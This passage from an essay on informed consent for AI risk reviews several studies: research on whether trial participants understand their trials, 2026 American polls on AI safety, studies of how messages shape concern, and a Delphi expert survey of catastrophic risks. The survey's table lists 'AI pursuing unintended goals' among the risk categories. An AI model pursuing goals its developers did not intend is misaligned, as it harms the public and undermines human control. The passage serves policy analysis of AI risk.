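Participants were more likely to know that they could leave than to know facts that might make them want to leave. On several items, including naming a risk, people did worse when they answered in their own words than when they chose from a list.

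Tam and colleagues found no significant improvement on any item over 30 years. Trials may have become harder to explain, or investigators may not have tried hard enough, but the data may also have been too sparse to show a modest improvement.

A later update by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*, covers 117 studies and 22,118 participants. Its figure for understanding the nature of the study is higher, at 91.4%, and its figure for random assignment is lower, at 39.4%. Its figure of 4.8% for placebos is hard to believe, because the lowest in any of the 14 studies reviewed by Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, was 13%. The pooled percentages are therefore rough, but both reviews found that many people join trials without understanding how they work.

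Medicine itself doesn't meet this standard of understanding, which could mean the standard is too high. Millum and Bromwich would agree, but they would still require the investigator to disclose the risks honestly. A company cannot assume that publishing a system card makes the public understand a danger, because most readers have no one to explain the card to them.

### Feeling informed

People often overestimate how much they have understood. In an Argentine study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe, 51% of trial participants rated their knowledge of their trial as high, but only 14% scored high when researchers tested them.

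Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, found a similar gap. They asked 334 American adults to imagine being patients considering a trial of a stroke drug. Each read one of three consent forms and then answered 14 questions without looking back at it. The longest form, at 21 pages, was the one the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used in the real trial. The researchers rewrote it as a 14-page form with simpler words and tables of risks, and also wrote a three-page form based on an FDA template.

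Of the 103 people who read the company's form, 96 said they felt well or very well informed, but only 32 correctly named the drug's most common risk. At least 64 (62%) therefore felt well informed without knowing that risk. It was correctly named by 68% of those who read the 14-page form and 57% of those who read the three-page form. The 14-page form also had the highest overall score, 79%, compared with 66% for the company's form and 69% for the shortest.

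These volunteers were healthy and had nothing at stake. Real patients might read more carefully, and they could also talk to the staff. But the company had hidden nothing about this risk in its form, and a clearer version more than doubled the share of readers who could name it. So a risk-imposer that writes the disclosure affects what people learn even when it tells them everything. Emanuel and colleagues blame unclear forms on legal caution and on standard wording required by ethics boards, not on a wish to conceal.

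### What Americans say about AI

Pollsters conducted three American polls on AI in September and October 2026, after a summer of incidents. The first two took place within days of Amodei's call to slow the development of the most advanced models.

Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. More respondents thought slowing AI development would be good (55%) than bad (13%), and 32% were unsure or did not answer. Most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, but NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* reports a margin of error of three points,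 so the rise could be due to chance.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled Americans on the speed of AI development. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% of adults called it "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Roughly eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

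CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most worry about AI models harming people by acting on their own, and even more worry about people using the models to harm others. Respondents tend to doubt that companies will manage AI responsibly by themselves. Yet very few want to stop AI completely, partly because respondents expect it to bring medical and scientific discoveries.

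Many people seem to want the United States both to develop AI safely and to lead other countries, and to choose safety when they can't have both. In the CBS poll, most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. When Reuters and Ipsos made people choose, 73% put safe and responsible development ahead of staying in front of other countries, while 23% chose staying in front.

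These results don't show whether people trust AI companies to report risks honestly, since someone might believe every figure in a system card and still think the company should do more. They also don't show how much respondents know. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, but that is weak evidence of knowledge, just as feeling well informed was for the stroke drug volunteers.

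Respondents may also see little point in learning more. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he didn't know where AI would end up and that "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Unlike a trial participant, who can withdraw, he has no comparable way to refuse.

### How messages change concern

Public concern also depends on what people have recently read. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that talk of extinction makes people forget the harms AI already causes. According to a review of the result in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), people who read such warnings became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes's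 announcement of the study, which gives a sample of 10,800 and says people consistently put present threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses first.

That is good evidence that individuals do not have a fixed supply of worry. As the 2026 review points out, it does not settle whether warnings about extinction divert the attention of regulators and funders.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public more involved in governing AI, argue that messages about extinction have not led to sustained action. They think that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect extinction to their own lives, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's result, since a warning can change how someone answers a survey without changing what they do afterwards.

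The most persuasive message, however, may not be the most useful one for informed consent. If people respond more to job losses than to a small chance of disaster, a company could promise to retrain workers and leave the disaster unmentioned. And if a short warning can raise measured concern, steady reassurance can presumably lower it, so a risk-imposer that controls the risk information would also have some influence over the polls.

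### The experts' estimates

Experts can judge risks that most poll respondents have never studied. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times. Between rounds, panellists see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and may change their own. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

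The experts assessed the harm that 24 kinds of risk might cause over the following five years. Each expert rated only the risks within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than \$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

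They did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organisations add no new precautions specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the average probabilities of a catastrophic outcome for five of the risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
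| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Developers racing one another | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, none fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and the combination of inequality and unemployment.

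The 21% figure also covers catastrophes without mass death, such as a cyberattack that cost \$150 billion and killed nobody, so it would be badly misleading as an estimate of the chance of mass death. Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave only 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, but they were considering events that killed roughly 800 million people.

The averages also hide disagreement, which Saeri and colleagues found was greatest over the chance of catastrophe. A reader can't simply combine the 24 risks either. If each had a 5% chance of catastrophe and all were independent, the chance of at least one would be

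$$1-0.95^{24}\approx 0.71.$$

The categories overlap, and one disaster could set off another, so the true total might be little more than the largest single figure. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the total, and they warn against inferring that it is high.

The panel may be more worried than experts in general. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey, and others nominated themselves. Specialists also tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. The researchers described the mitigations in a single sentence, so one expert may have imagined strict licensing while another imagined a voluntary code.

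Even so, the study covers the whole industry and compares two courses of action, which a developer's rating of its own model does not. The experts thought that affordable precautions would nearly halve the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, and that estimate is material to exposed people deciding whether to accept the present course. The core researchers declare no competing interests, but some panellists may work for organisations with a stake in AI, and an Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design.

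The panel cannot replace an evaluator with inside access. Most panellists presumably knew only what developers had published, and they gave their estimates before the incidents of 2026. If the developers had left something out, hundreds of experts could have missed it together, like the 101 voters who all read the same summary. The panel's estimates are a reason to question a developer's reassurance, but they cannot establish that a particular model is more dangerous than its developer claims.

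The experts also rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility for acting to governments and to developers of general-purpose AI. One panellist wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

### What a poll can refute

Answering a poll does not authorise anyone to impose a risk. The question describes no particular model, nobody has promised to stop if the respondent says no, and 1,277 respondents cannot accept a danger on behalf of everyone else. Even a large majority in favour would not amount to collective authorisation, which requires a fair decision procedure, and it would not show that the majority understood the risk.

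But a poll can refute a claim about what the public has accepted. If an AI company argued that people have accepted the risks of its research because hundreds of millions of them use its products, the Reuters/Ipsos figures would count strongly against that claim in the United States. Even if every respondent who was unsure or didn't answer was content with the present pace, 55% would still welcome a slowdown, which is a majority even after allowing for the three-point margin of error.

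The company could reply that most respondents know little about AI. That may be true, but it weakens the company's own argument, because people who know little about a risk have not knowingly accepted it. Ignorance weakens a refusal, such as the taxi passenger's, less than it weakens consent.

The polls are a weaker rebuttal than some critics of AI might like. Wanting a slowdown is different from refusing the technology, and very few Americans want to stop it. An elected government may also act against public opinion, as it sometimes does on taxes, and claim authority from the election, though a company has no such mandate. All three polls were American, and roughly 96% of the people exposed to any global risk live elsewhere.

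A company can also commission its own polls. It might ask whether people want their country to lead in AI, or run five polls and publish the most favourable. As with safety tests, the remedy is for the company to publish the exact questions and every result.

Polls would be more useful if they tested knowledge as well as opinion. Researchers could adapt the consent-form experiment by randomly assigning people to read either a developer's summary of a model's risks or an outside evaluator's report on the same model. They could then ask readers what the main dangers are and whether those dangers are acceptable to them. If the evaluator's readers named more of the dangers and accepted them less often, the developer's summary probably omitted or buried something material.
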